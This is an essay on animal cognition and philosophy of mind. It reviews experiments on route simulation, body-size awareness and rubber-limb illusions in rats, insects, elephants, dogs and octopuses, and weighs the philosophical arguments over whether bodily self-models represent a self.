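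When the rat was away from home, the paths traced by its hippocampal sequences ended more often at the home well than anywhere else. They matched the route the rat was about to take better than the route it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials of the day, when each combination of start and goal was new. If the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences tended to follow that route instead. The hippocampus can therefore put together a route that the rat has not yet run. The arena had no barriers, so the experiment did not test whether such sequences can represent a way around an obstacle.

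An animal's brain can represent a route without the animal considering it. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* that activity in rats' hippocampus alternated between representing two upcoming paths about eight times a second. Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths* reports that this alternation grew stronger near the decision point but did not appear to directly control which path the rats chose.

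### Keeping simulated trips apart from real ones

Hills, a psychologist, and Butterfill, a philosopher, argue that an animal that chooses between routes by simulating them needs a primitive sense of self. They compare two models of how the animal might do it.

In the naive inhibition model, an animal that cannot decide blocks the last stage of action, so it stops moving. Its brain picks a route at random and reactivates memories linked to that route, with each recalled scene prompting the next. It repeats this until it has enough information to choose, and then the block lifts. The model accounts for the recordings and needs no new ability, but its flaw is that simulated events change the animal's memories and needs just as real ones would. The animal would therefore acquire false memories every time it deliberated. After simulating eating all the strawberries on the left, for example, it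 would represent them as gone and itself as fed.

The crude self-actuating model avoids this in three steps:

1. A clone process marks off the animal's current state from the simulation, though it need not literally copy that state.
2. A simulation process runs along a route, and whatever happens there changes only the simulated animal.
3. A merge process transfers some of the results to the real animal. It keeps the information that there are strawberries on the left and discards the information that they have been eaten.

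Hills and Butterfill call each coherent simulated sequence of viewpoints a q-self, because it is a query about a possible future. The p-self, or primal self, arises when the animal treats one sequence as its actual one. It lasts only as long as the deliberation, and the animal need not connect it with the p-self of an earlier choice. Hills and Butterfill expect a robot could have a p-self, and they say the p-self falls far short of human self-awareness.

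Their argument applies only where simulation and action alter the same records. Some records may not need a tag. A stride counter does not advance while a rat stands still, and a simulated meal does not fill the stomach. The risk of confusion is greater for memories of places, because the same place cells are active in real and simulated visits. People sometimes remember an imagined event as real. A rat would make the same mistake if it treated a feeder as empty after only simulating a visit.

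The claim that the tag amounts to a sense of self is harder to accept. Hills and Butterfill write that telling actual viewpoints from others "just is distinguishing the self from things that are not the self". But a simulated run down the left arm is a possible run by the same rat, so the tag only separates what the rat is doing from what it might do.

A switch that blocks certain changes to memory during simulation might be enough. Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences nearly all coincided with brief bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples, when the theta rhythm, which is strong during exploration, was weak. In such cases, the state of the hippocampus could itself act as the switch. But the alternation that Kay and colleagues found keeps time with the theta rhythm, according to Nautilus' *In brain waves scientists see neurons juggle possible futures*, so the brain would need some other way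 to mark those paths as merely possible.

Hills and Butterfill reply in advance that the mechanism does not matter, and that any system that simulates in this way and makes the distinction has a p-self. A memory switch meets that definition, but the word "self" then adds little to the description of what the switch does. They also argue that the merge process must sort the rewards of the q-self from those of the p-self, which makes the p-self a subject of experience in a minimal sense. The sorting requires more than a corollary discharge does, since it applies to a whole imagined journey, with its places, food and dangers, and not just to the effects of one movement. It could still work without marking whose records it is sorting, because they could belong to only one animal. The tag is therefore best understood as implicit self-related information. It would look more like an explicit self-representation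 if the rat also used it to judge whether its body would fit through a gap on the simulated route.

### Stored vectors in insects

Insects can also take routes they have never travelled, which researchers long regarded as a sign of a mental map. Voegeli and colleagues trained desert ants, in channels that hid the landscape, to visit feeder A, 4.5 metres from the nest, and feeder B, 5.7 metres from the nest in a direction 45 degrees to one side. They then removed the feeders and opened a new channel that led from A towards B in one direction and away from B in the other. Of 60 ants trained on both feeders, 40 made their first U-turn on B's side. Of 17 ants that knew only feeder A, eight made it on one side and nine on the other.

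An ant that remembers the vector from the nest to each feeder can find this shortcut by subtracting A's vector from B's. The result has a length of √(4.5² + 5.7² − 2 × 4.5 × 5.7 × cos 45°), or about 4.1 metres. The ants' errors support this explanation. The channel walls let them see only a strip of sky, which distorts their compass by a known amount, and their searches peaked closer to where a distorted compass would place feeder B than to its true position.

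Bumblebees can store several such vectors at once. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) trained bees to walk between their hive and a feeder under polarised light, which the bees used as a compass. After three days the researchers rotated the light by 90 degrees. At first many bees left the feeder in the direction they had learned in training, which was now wrong, but over repeated trips they switched to the correct one. The researchers then carried these bees from the hive to the feeder, so that they had no outward walk to integrate. The bees still mostly headed in the correct direction, so they had stored a new home vector. They also searched a little at the old location, so they had kept the old vector too.

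Fruit flies can steer by an even simpler memory. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* describes neurons in the central complex that appear to encode the direction a fly wants to go. They use the same frame of reference as the fly's heading signal, so comparing the two can steer it left or right. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, let tethered flies walk in the dark along a virtual corridor that smelled of cider vinegar. Wind was the only external cue to direction. The flies followed the corridor's edge, repeatedly leaving the smell and returning to it. While they were outside, a group of these goal neurons signalled the direction back. When the researchers removed the corridor, the flies kept walking in the remembered direction for hundreds of millimetres. They seem to store the direction to the edge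 but not the distance.

These experiments are evidence of stored directions and distances, not of simulated routes. In rats, brain activity can run ahead along one path and then along an alternative, but none of these experiments recorded this in insects. Seelig and Jayaraman's recordings were too slow to show whether the patch of activity marks a fly's current heading or the one it is about to take, but even predicting the next turn would be much less than simulating a journey. An ant that subtracts one vector from another has to keep its current position separate from the places it remembers. It could do this by holding them in different groups of neurons, without simulating a viewpoint at either feeder, in which case it would not have a p-self by Hills and Butterfill's definition.

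## Knowing the size, shape and limits of one's own body

An animal that knows the direction and distance home may still meet a gap too narrow for its body or a trench too wide for its legs. To choose well before it moves, it has to compare the obstacle with some estimate of its own size or reach. Two simpler processes can produce similar behaviour. With a fixed reflex, the animal turns sideways or back whenever a gap looks narrower than some set width. With trial and error, it pushes in, hits the edges and adjusts.

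These explanations make different predictions. A fixed reflex depends on the gap alone, so large and small animals should react alike to the same gap. An animal that relies on trial and error should make mistakes at first and improve only after touching the obstacle. An animal with a stored estimate of its body should react according to its own size before it touches anything. It should also err in a predictable direction if an experimenter changes its body or the experience from which it learned its size.

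### Gaps measured against the body

Ravi and colleagues filmed bumblebees with wingspans of 18 to 33 millimetres flying through slots of different widths. Bees of every size flew completely sideways through the narrowest slots, but at 60 millimetres only the larger bees tended to turn. Bees of different sizes differed most at the widths in between. When the researchers divided the width of each slot by the wingspan of the bee that flew through it, the turns of all the bees fell along a single curve. A reflex tuned to one absolute width could not produce this result.

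The time the bees spent swinging from side to side depended on the same ratio. It was proportional to (*G*/*W*)^−1.84, where *G* is the width of the slot and *W* the wingspan. A 40-millimetre slot is 2 wingspans wide for a bee with a wingspan of 20 millimetres, but only 1.25 wingspans wide for a bee with a wingspan of 32 millimetres. The larger bee should therefore swing for about 2.4 times as long.

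Trial and error is harder to rule out. The researchers removed the wall after each flight and kept sessions to 30 minutes, so few bees could have encountered it often. But they did not mark individual bees, and all the bees were experienced fliers that may have hit many obstacles outdoors. *Bees exhibit behavioural flexibility to learned visual cues* describes studies in which bumblebees learned safe routes past transparent obstacles that they could barely see. Ravi and colleagues doubt that collisions alone could teach a bee to turn by the right amount, because wing damage never heals. That is a reason to expect another process, but the experiment did not test for one.

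People also judge gaps relative to their bodies. They begin to turn their shoulders when an opening is less than about 1.5 times their shoulder width. *Information Is Where You Find It* explains how vision can provide the scale. On flat ground, the horizon crosses every upright object at the height of the viewer's eyes, so a doorway half as wide as the distance from its base to the horizon line is half an eye height wide. To know whether she will fit, a walker must also have learned her shoulder width in eye heights. A backpack makes her wider without raising her eyes, so she has to recalibrate.

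Fruit flies learn a scale of this kind early in adult life. An adult fly cannot grow, because its skeleton is hard, but its size depends on how well it fed as a larva. It can climb across gaps of up to about 1.7 times its body length, or roughly 4.4 millimetres. Before an attempt it strokes the air above its head with its forelegs, and if the gap is far too wide it turns away. Researchers can therefore record whether the fly decides to try separately from whether it succeeds.

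Tammo Krause, Laura Spindler and their colleagues used gap crossing to study how fruit flies learn their body size in *Drosophila acquires a long-lasting body-size memory from visual feedback* (2019). According to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Memory research* (2019), flies raised in the dark tried to cross gaps that were far too wide significantly more often than flies raised in a normal cycle of light and dark. Flies normally learn their size from parallax, the shift of nearby objects across the eye as they walk. When the researchers reduced the parallax while the flies were learning their size, the flies later made fewer attempts to cross, as if they were smaller. The direction of this error makes sense because a stride of length *s* shifts the image of a stripe at distance *d* by an angle of about *s*/*d*, so a fly with shorter legs would see less parallax.

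Once a fly has learned its size, it seems to remember it for life. Flies that spent three days in normal light and then 21 days in darkness made as many climbing attempts as three-day-old flies. Stress can erase the memory during the first two hours after training, and the fly cannot use it until 12 hours have passed.

The flies' climbing decisions depend on the conditions in which they grew up, so they are not a fixed reflex. Trial and error at gaps does not explain the results either, since *Integrative Biomimetics of Autonomous Hexapedal Locomotion* (Dürr, Arena and colleagues, 2019) reports that flies do not need to practise climbing to calibrate themselves. The flies must store some information about their bodies, which can be wrong in either direction. But this may be only a conversion factor between image motion and the reach of their legs. The experiments tested it only in decisions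 about climbing, so they do not show whether a fly can use it for anything else.

Hermit crabs carry a shell and often exchange it for one of another size or shape, which changes how much room they need. In *Hermit crabs perceive the extent of their virtual bodies*, Sonoda, Asakura and colleagues (2012) sent 72 land hermit crabs down a corridor with six partitions, which jutted in alternately from the left and the right. The space between partitions was the length of the crab's shell plus a margin of up to 20 millimetres. Crabs turned their bodies further when the margin was smaller. The researchers then glued a plastic plate, 15 millimetres square, to the right rear of some shells. Crabs with plates turned further than crabs without them at both margins compared, 5 and 10 millimetres.

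During right turns the plate sometimes touched a partition, which may have rotated the crab. During left turns the plate never touched a partition, yet crabs with plates still turned further than crabs without them. Sonoda and colleagues conclude that the crabs first noticed the plate when they struggled to balance and when it hit partitions on the right, and then treated it as part of their bodies.

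The left turns are good evidence against a reflex triggered by touch, but an awkward load could also explain them. The plate unbalanced the crabs, and a third fell over soon after the researchers attached it. All could walk within ten minutes, but they may still have swung wide at every corner. Sonoda and colleagues reply that crabs with plates turned less when the margin was 20 millimetres. But crabs without plates also turned less as the margin grew, so unbalanced crabs should do the same. Testing crabs with a compact weight as heavy as the plate would separate the two explanations, because the weight would disturb their balance without making them wider.

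Vertebrates also make judgements of this kind. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* lists snakes, rats, ferrets, crows and dogs among the animals that choose openings of the right size. Researchers have tested whether a fish, the cleaner wrasse, can learn its own size from a mirror. In *Body size awareness matters when dogs decide whether to detour an obstacle*, dogs met one opening at a time and approached more slowly when it was too small for them, so they had judged it before trying to get through.

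### The body as the obstacle

In a second group of tests, the animal's own weight prevents it from finishing a task. The idea comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's observations of children. An adult asks a toddler to hand over the blanket that the toddler is sitting on. In a later version, the child has to push a shopping cart to a parent, but must stand on a mat attached to the back of the cart to reach the handle. Children begin to solve these problems at around 18 to 24 months. Younger ones stay on the blanket and eventually give up.

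Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, adapted the cart test for 12 female Asian elephants in Thailand. They used a one-metre rope to tie a stick to a rubber mat two metres long. An elephant walked onto the mat, picked up the stick on command and had to pass it to an experimenter in front of her. She could do so only after stepping off the mat, because her weight on it held the stick back.

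In one control condition, the stick lay in the same place but was not attached to the mat, so an elephant that had only learned to step off before handing over a stick would step off here too. In the other, an experimenter tugged the mat while the elephant passed flip-flops from one side to the other. This tested whether feeling the mat move was enough to make elephants step off. Every elephant completed 48 trials in each condition.

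| Condition | Trials in which the elephant left the mat (mean of 48) | Same, first session only (mean of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Stick tied to the mat | 42.3 | 9.5 |
| Stick not tied to the mat | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Experimenter tugs the mat | 12.1 | 4.4 |

Six elephants succeeded on their first trial with the tied stick. Eight elephants were tested with the tied stick before the loose one, and they left the mat in only about 4 of 48 trials with the loose stick, so they had not simply learned a habit of stepping off.

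The controls do less to rule out trial and error within a single trial. Each elephant had up to a minute to keep trying, and elephants tugged at the tied stick about 11 times a minute. An elephant that pulled, failed and moved her feet to get a better position could have stepped off the mat without working out what was holding it down. Dale and Plotnik acknowledge this possibility. Researchers studying children had also put a heavy weight on the mat in place of the child, to compare how children dealt with a different obstacle. Dale and Plotnik could not find an object heavy enough to hold a mat down against an elephant's pull.

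*Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle* (Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with pet dogs and added a control that the elephant study lacked. The dog stood on a mat and had to give its owner a toy. The researchers attached the toy to the mat in the main condition and to the ground in the control. The dog could not lift the toy in either case, but leaving the mat helped only when the toy was attached to it. A dog that steps aside whenever a toy is stuck should leave the mat equally often in both conditions.

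On the first trial, 27 of 32 dogs left the mat when the toy was attached to it, compared with 14 of 32 when the toy was attached to the ground. Dogs also left sooner when the toy was attached to the mat, and more often with the toy still in their mouths. Only 5 of 49 dogs left when the toy was loose or when an experimenter tugged the mat. Lenkei and colleagues infer that the dogs understood the effects of their own actions. The tug felt much the same whoever caused it, but most dogs reacted only when they had caused it themselves.

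A dog holding a toy fixed to the ground also cannot walk far without letting go. The researchers therefore separately measured how soon the hind feet left the mat, which a dog could manage while still holding the toy. Over all the trials, the hind feet came off sooner when the toy was attached to the mat than when it was fixed to the ground, but the difference was not significant in the first trials alone. Dogs also left the mat faster in later trials than in the first. The hind-foot result, which is the cleanest comparison, may therefore partly reflect learning during the test, although many dogs solved the problem at the first attempt.

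Chris Moore and colleagues found that toddlers who solved the cart problem more efficiently were also more likely to pass the mark test, even after allowing for age. Dogs fail the mark test but pass the body-as-obstacle test, so understanding that one's body is in the way does not depend on recognising it in a mirror. Lenkei and colleagues suggest that dogs may fail the mark test because they rely more on smell and sound than on sight.

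### Borrowed tails, paws and arms

The hermit crab's plate changed the shape of what the animal carried. Other researchers have used versions of the rubber-hand illusion to change which objects an animal's nervous system treats as parts of its body. The experimenter strokes a false limb and the hidden real one at the same time, then threatens or pinches the false one. If the animal has incorporated the false limb into its body model, it should defend itself.

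In the crucial control condition, the experimenter strokes the real and false limbs out of step. The animal still sees a false limb being touched and feels touches on its own skin, so any difference in its reaction must come from the match between the seen and felt strokes. General alarm at the pinch, the effect of being stroked and a tendency to react to anything that looks like a limb cannot explain the difference.

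*Multisensory modulation of body ownership in mice* (Buckmaster, Rathmann-Bloch and colleagues, 2020) describes how Wada and colleagues first produced a rubber-tail illusion in male mice. When experimenters stroked the rubber tail and the real tail in time with each other, the mice responded to a grasp on the rubber tail as if someone had grasped their own. They responded less when the strokes were out of step or when a barrier hid the rubber tail. Buckmaster and colleagues tested mice of both sexes, comparing a minute of matched stroking with a minute in which the brushes swept through the air above both tails. Of the 15 mice with usable data, 14 reacted more strongly to the grasp after real stroking. This comparison is weaker than one between matched and mismatched strokes, because the mice in the other condition felt no touch at all.

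Hayatou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice*, studied the forepaw, which a mouse normally sees when it handles food. They held the heads of ten mice still and hid each mouse's right forelimb beneath a platform. Two mechanical brushes stroked the hidden limb and a 3D-printed copy for two minutes, either in step or out of step. A sharp object then shot towards the copy. All the mice glanced at it. After matched strokes they looked towards it again and held their gaze there for several seconds, but after mismatched strokes their eyes returned to their resting position.

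When a white block replaced the false limb, matched strokes still had an effect, but a much smaller one. A mouse could learn that seeing an object touched predicts a touch on its paw, and so expect something to hit its paw when something approached the object. This association should form as readily with a block as with a false limb, so it may explain the small effect with the block but not the additional effect with the false limb. The pupil measurements are harder to interpret. The pupils widened after the threat in every condition, but with the false limb they widened less after matched strokes than after mismatched ones. If widening indicates alarm, the opposite result would fit the illusion better.

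In 2025 Sumire Kawashima and Yuzuru Ikeda extended the illusion beyond mammals in *Rubber arm illusion in octopus*. They hid one arm of a plain-body octopus behind a partition and placed a soft gel arm in view. According to Scientific American's *Freaky ‘Rubber Hand’ Illusion Works on Octopuses, Too*, they stroked both arms with tweezers for about eight seconds, then kept stroking only the false arm. All six octopuses that met the conditions for testing reacted defensively.

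Cadete and Longo (2025), in *Body ownership*, report that after matched stroking, the octopuses pulled back the real arm in 79 per cent of trials when the experimenters pinched the false one. They changed posture in 56 per cent, changed colour in 47 per cent and fled in 25 per cent. They pulled back the arm in at most 10 per cent of trials in each of three control conditions, in which the strokes were out of step, there was no stroking, or the real arm was curved while the false one was straight.

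The condition with the curved arm helps to rule out simple association, as the white block does in mice. An octopus that had merely learned to associate a touch on the gel arm with a touch on its own should have reacted whatever the position of its own arm. But the effect occurred only when the arm it saw matched the position of its own. An octopus must therefore be able to compare information about its arm's posture with what it sees. This is surprising, because octopus arms can organise movements largely on their own, and the octopus brain lacks the orderly map of the body found in the mammalian cortex. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was probably a worm-like animal that lived about 600 million years ago, so Cadete and Longo think the ability evolved separately in the two lineages.

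Researchers disagree about how much to read into these reactions. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Octopuses fall for the rubber hand illusion just like humans*, thinks they suggest that octopuses have "quite a rich body image". Cadete and Longo also offer a more modest interpretation, that the octopus has a sophisticated system for organising its defences but does not experience owning an arm as people report doing. The data fit this interpretation equally well, but they do show that the boundary of the body an octopus defends can change, and that the nervous system sets it partly by timing.

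### From a measure to a cause

A bee that measures a slot in wingspans learns about the slot, using its own body only as the unit. The bee also turns to fit through narrow slots, since its body is only about half as long as its wingspan, but it could do this by following a rule for how far to turn at each ratio of slot width to wingspan. Neither ability requires the bee to treat its own body as one of the objects in front of it.

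The mat problem is different if an animal solves it by understanding why the stick will not move. The elephant has to connect the stick to the rope, the rope to the mat, and the mat to her own weight on it. She then treats her body as she would a boulder on the mat, and moves it for the same reason. *That dog won't fit* uses a definition of body awareness, from research on toddlers, that requires this ability to hold information about one's body in mind as an object of attention, in relation to other objects.

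Judging size against one's own body and recognizing one's body as an obstacle are different kinds of task, because an animal can use its body as a unit of measure without recognizing it as the cause of a problem. This does not mean that bees and elephants differ in kind. *Influence of agility training on body-size and object solidity perception* treats body size and the body as an obstacle as two building blocks of the same ecological self. An elephant might succeed with a much simpler rule, such as stepping aside when a pull meets resistance and the mat shifts underfoot. Most dogs stayed put when someone else moved the mat, which counts against the simplest version of this rule but does not rule out one that applies only when the dog's own pull moves the mat.

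The evidence therefore supports a difference in how flexibly these animals use information about their bodies, and gives some reason to suspect that elephants and dogs differ from the others in kind. Researchers have run a test with children that is still missing for these animals. A dog could be given a mat that is held down sometimes by the dog's own weight and sometimes by a box it can push away. If, from the first trial, the dog moved whichever was holding the mat down, without first tugging and shifting about, it would be treating its body as one possible cause among others. No such test is possible for a bee in front of a slot, because the bee can adjust only its own body.

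## Whether bodily self-models represent a self

Ants keep a record of their own position, fruit flies remember something about their size, and many dogs step off a mat when their weight is holding a toy down. Philosophers who accept these findings disagree about whether this behavior requires an internal state that represents the animal itself. Some hold that any animal that perceives and moves its body already represents itself, in a simpler form than thought. Others hold that an animal's nervous system uses information about the animal without representing the animal, much as a map drawn from one viewpoint need not show the viewer.

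*De Se Content and De Hinc Content* (Schellenberg 2016) illustrates the options with five maps. One shows only the terrain. The others add a dot, which is either unlabelled or labelled with a name such as "Sam", with "here" or with "me". Only the map marked "me" shows its user as herself. A hiker can still find a hut with the map marked "here", because she can work out the hut's direction from that point. An animal's internal map could include a self-model whether it works like the "here" map or the "me" map, because both track the animal's location. The dispute is about whether an animal's self-model ever contains anything like the label "me".

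### The case for leaving the self out

In *Thought without Representation* (1986), John Perry imagined an isolated people called the Z-landers, who never leave their country, never talk to outsiders and have no name for the place. When one of them says that it is raining, the others close their windows. The remark is true only if it is raining in Z-land, but no word in it refers to Z-land, so Perry called the place an unarticulated constituent of the remark. The Z-landers can leave the place out because it never varies. If they began to telephone people abroad, they would need a way to say where it was raining.

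Kristina Musholt applies this idea to perception and the sense of one's own body. An animal's joint sensors can register only its own joints, so the animal does not need to keep track of whose joints they are. *Self-consciousness and intersubjectivity* (Musholt, 2012) takes its definitions of explicit and implicit representation from the psychologists Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner. An animal represents a fact explicitly if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate that fact. A fact is implicit if no part of the state refers to it and it is conveyed only by how the state works in context.

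Suppose someone sees a red lamp on her desk. The lamp is red, she is seeing it rather than imagining it, and she is the one seeing it. She can reach for the switch by representing only the first of these facts explicitly and leaving the other two implicit. To think "I see a red lamp", she has to represent all three explicitly. On Musholt's account, an animal reaching for a fruit likewise represents only the fruit explicitly.

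One of Musholt's arguments in *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?* is that representing itself explicitly would unnecessarily burden an organism that can deal with its surroundings without doing so. This is a reason not to assume that an organism represents itself this way, but it is weak evidence that it doesn't, since nobody has measured the burden and the representation might have other uses.

Her other argument starts from a mistake that people cannot make about themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Wittgenstein's example of a person in a tangle of bodies who sees a broken arm and wrongly takes it to be her own. If she instead feels a pain in an arm, it makes no sense for her to wonder who is in pain. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Musholt reasons that if experience represented a self, it could in principle represent the wrong one,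 and the immunity would be hard to explain. If experience does not represent a self, it cannot misidentify one. A person can then move directly from the pain to the thought "I am in pain", because feeling pain in this way only ever concerns the person who feels it. In a discussion below the essay, Musholt grants that she may not have a convincing argument that rival views cannot explain the immunity, so it supports her view without refuting the others.

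The experiment in which octopuses defended a gel arm shows that an animal can be wrong about which objects belong to its body, and Musholt's account allows for this. It doesn't show that an animal can mistake something else for itself, because the touch each octopus felt was on its own arm. Each octopus mistook the arm it saw for the arm it felt, which resembles the mistake about the broken arm.

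Musholt thinks an explicit self-representation becomes useful when a subject contrasts its own states with those of others. If one person can see a book that is hidden from another, she may realise that she sees it and the other does not. Seeing the book is then something that could have been true of someone else, so it makes sense to represent who sees it. Musholt concludes that self-consciousness requires awareness of other subjects. This claim is much stronger than Perry's, whose example shows only that a fixed constituent can go unmentioned. Other minds may not be the only thing that makes an animal treat itself as one case among several.

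### Self-representation without concepts

José Luis Bermúdez, Musholt's main opponent, begins with a problem about the word "I". A child learning the word must learn that each speaker uses it to refer to herself *as herself*, so she must already be able to think of herself in that way. Explaining this ability by her mastery of "I" would therefore be circular. To avoid the circle, Bermúdez looks for states that represent the self without concepts. A state has nonconceptual content when a creature can be in that state without having the concepts needed to describe the content.

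Bermúdez argues that vision and the sense of one's own body share three features with "I"-thoughts: they refer to their subject, and not by accident; they bear directly on what the subject does; and they are immune to error through misidentification. When an animal sees a fruit as within reach, what it sees depends on the length of its own arm, prompts it to reach, and leaves no question about who can reach the fruit. In *The bodily self*, Bermúdez holds that primitive forms of self-awareness like this occur throughout the animal kingdom and count as self-consciousness. He does not think every perceiver is self-conscious, however. In *Ecological Perception and the Notion of a Nonconceptual Point of View*, he argues that the information about oneself that Gibson found in vision is not enough even for primitive self-awareness.

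Each mark is open to challenge. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a society in which each person has a letter from B to Z on the chest and the letter A on the inside of the wrist. People use the chest letters to report what others do and "A" to report what they do themselves. "A" always refers to the person using it, yet people might read their own wrists just as they read other people's chests, without realising that the reports are about themselves. So a sign can always refer to its user and still not express self-consciousness. Bermúdez can reply that the marks have to occur together, and that a report read off a wrist lacks the direct link to action. But the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that self-consciousness has any deep link to action. A person meeting Jones at an airport will wave at a man only if she believes that he is Jones, and they think Perry's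 discovery about the sugar explains his behaviour in the same ordinary way. Musholt challenges the appeal to immunity, arguing that the idea doesn't apply to a state that doesn't represent a subject.

In Schellenberg's summary, Christopher Peacocke distinguishes three degrees of self-representation. A creature at Degree 0 is conscious and can represent places around it, including a "here", but it does not represent itself. Peacocke's example is a sea creature that drifts through its food and releases chemicals when it is near something dangerous. At Degree 1 a creature represents itself without concepts, for example by perceiving a tree as being in front of it. At Degree 2 it has the concept "I".

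A review of Peacocke's book *The Mirror of the World* quotes the claim that a squirrel, an octopus and a human can share "literally the same type" of first-person content. Such content has the same condition for being correct in each animal. If a squirrel perceives a branch as ahead of itself, its perception is correct only if the branch is ahead of that squirrel. On this account, a squirrel needs no further mental sophistication to represent itself, and could do so without ever comparing itself with another squirrel.

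Gareth Evans observed that a person can know he is in front of a house simply by seeing it, although nothing he sees corresponds to "I". Peacocke answers that this is true of the objects the person sees but leaves open the way he sees them. His answer is fair, and it exposes a weakness in the comparison with a map, because a viewer's perception might represent her even if the scene does not show her. The conditions under which her perception is correct do not settle whether it represents her, either. The Z-landers' remark about rain is correct only if it is raining in Z-land, yet nothing in the remark stands for Z-land.

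Schellenberg and Peacocke agree that a creature can be conscious without representing itself, but they disagree about how much such a creature can do. Peacocke holds that moving one's body intentionally requires at least Degree 1 self-representation. Schellenberg argues that the creature needs only to represent "here" and directions such as up, down, left and right, which are fixed by the ways its body can move. It can then see a glass as within reach from here and reach for it. "Here" is in fact where the creature is, but the creature need not represent it as "the place where I am".

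When an animal moves, "here" refers to a new place, but "me" still refers to the same animal. According to Schellenberg, a creature with a "me" can represent another animal as angry at it, and not just as angry at this place. A monkey that a rival threatened beside a fig tree might then stay wary of that rival at the river. This wariness would not be conclusive evidence of a "me", because the monkey could simply have learned that the rival is dangerous wherever it appears. The monkey would also have to distinguish a rival that is angry at it from one that is angry at another monkey nearby. This distinction is close to the contrast with others that Musholt requires.

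### The argument from predictive processing

The most inclusive conclusion comes from a theory of how brains work in general. According to predictive processing, a brain continually predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the mismatch between prediction and input. Someone who expects a mug on her desk and finds none can revise her expectation or fetch a mug. Some mismatches are only noise, so the brain gives more weight to those it expects to be reliable. The standard version of the theory identifies attention with this weighting. Wotton (2024), in *The Philosopher and the Beetle*, argues that the theory then implies that any animal capable of attention can explicitly represent itself:

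1. Animals perform actions that normally affect only themselves, such as eating and scratching. They guide these actions with information that normally concerns only themselves, such as where an itch is. Perry, in later work, called a store of such information a self-notion, and having one is enough for having a self-model.
2. A self-model can be wrong, as when someone feels flushed without blushing. The brain therefore faces mismatches between its self-model and its senses.
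3. An animal with attention has to weight these mismatches too, which means that it attends to itself.
4. An animal explicitly represents whatever it attends to, so it explicitly represents itself.

The argument depends on what "explicitly" means. Wotton uses a definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which information is explicit if some physical state of the system carries it and the system has a way of interpreting that state. A prediction about the angle of a leg meets this definition, but it makes explicit the angle of the leg. On the definition Musholt uses, whose leg it is can remain implicit. She can therefore accept that a beetle attends to its leg but deny that it represents the beetle the leg belongs to. Wotton's conclusion follows only if attending to information that always happens to be about oneself is the same as attending to oneself.

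Wotton allows that anyone who finds the conclusion unbelievable can reject the theory of attention, reject Perry's account of self-knowledge, or deny that every organism that adapts to its surroundings works by predictive processing. Dennett expresses the opposite intuition when he writes that a hermit crab's organisation implies a shell but that the crab "doesn't go in for self-representation". However, hermit crabs turned further at corners with a plate on the shell, so something in the crab seems to track how far its shell extends. This makes the crab's self-model richer than Dennett's remark suggests, but it doesn't show that the crab has a state that stands for the crab.

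### Four tests

Experiments can test whether a bodily self-model can be wrong about the animal, and whether an experimenter can change the model without changing the body, or the reverse. They can also test whether the animal uses the model for several tasks and combines it with other kinds of information about itself.

The tests of error, separate change and reuse show whether an animal has a lasting self-model and how widely it uses that model, but they do not show that the model represents a subject. The Z-landers' belief that it is raining passes all three tests without representing Z-land. The belief can be false, a trickster with a hose can change it without changing the weather, and the Z-landers use it to decide whether to close windows, carry umbrellas or cancel picnics.

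Even combining information may not be enough, because Z-landers can say that it is cold and raining without naming the place. Evans's Generality Constraint, which *Self-concernment without self-reference* uses to defend the traditional view that self-consciousness requires concepts, gives a stricter form of the test. Evans held that anyone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad can also think that John is sad. The test for an animal is whether it can attribute the same property to itself and to something else, depending on which of them has it.

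| Test | Cricket's filter | Ant's stride value | Bee's size estimate | Elephant's step off the mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can be wrong about the animal | Yes | Yes, if the ant stores one | Not shown | Not shown |
| Can change separately | Yes | Yes, if the ant stores one | Not tested | Not tested |
| Serves several tasks | No evidence | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Combines different information | No evidence | Direction and distance only | No evidence | Possibly |

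The cricket's filter can be wrong, since it dampens hearing even when a cricket without a forewing sings silently, and an experimenter can change it through a single neuron. But the cricket's wind-sensitive neurons have their own separate inhibition, so there is no sign of a single internal signal of singing that serves many purposes. No recording connects the filter's signal with the cricket's size or position either. The filter tracks whether a chirp is under way and does not need to represent which animal is chirping.

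The errors of ants on stilts do not show that an ant stores a stride length. Ants that counted strides would make the same errors, and only their estimate of the distance home would be wrong. The ant's record of its position can more clearly be wrong, because carrying an ant to its nest changes its position but not the record. The record also serves more than one task, since ants use it to run home and seem to combine vectors to find shortcuts between feeders.

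The ant still combines only directions and distances, which fit on a map marked "here". One could test the stride value by checking whether ants on stilts also misjudge how wide a gap they can step across. If the two errors matched in size, the ants would probably be using one estimate of leg length both to measure distance and to judge gaps.

The evidence is weaker for bees. Their collisions may come from clumsy flying rather than a mistaken estimate of their size, and they may have no separate record of it that could be wrong. Nobody has altered a bee's estimate the way rearing in the dark alters a fruit fly's. Bees adjust both their sideways swings and their turn to their wingspan, but these are parts of one manoeuvre. Bees also enter holes on foot. If rearing conditions that distorted their judgement of slots in flight also distorted their judgement of holes on foot in the same direction,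 the natural explanation would be a single stored size.

The evidence for the elephant is weakest on the tests that the ant passes, mainly because researchers have not run them on elephants. Elephants sometimes left the mat when an experimenter merely tugged it, but this may have been a mistake about the mat rather than about their bodies. The elephant's case is strongest on combining information. She has combined her own position and weight with facts about the mat and the stick if she understands why the stick will not move, but not if she is following a simple rule for stepping aside.

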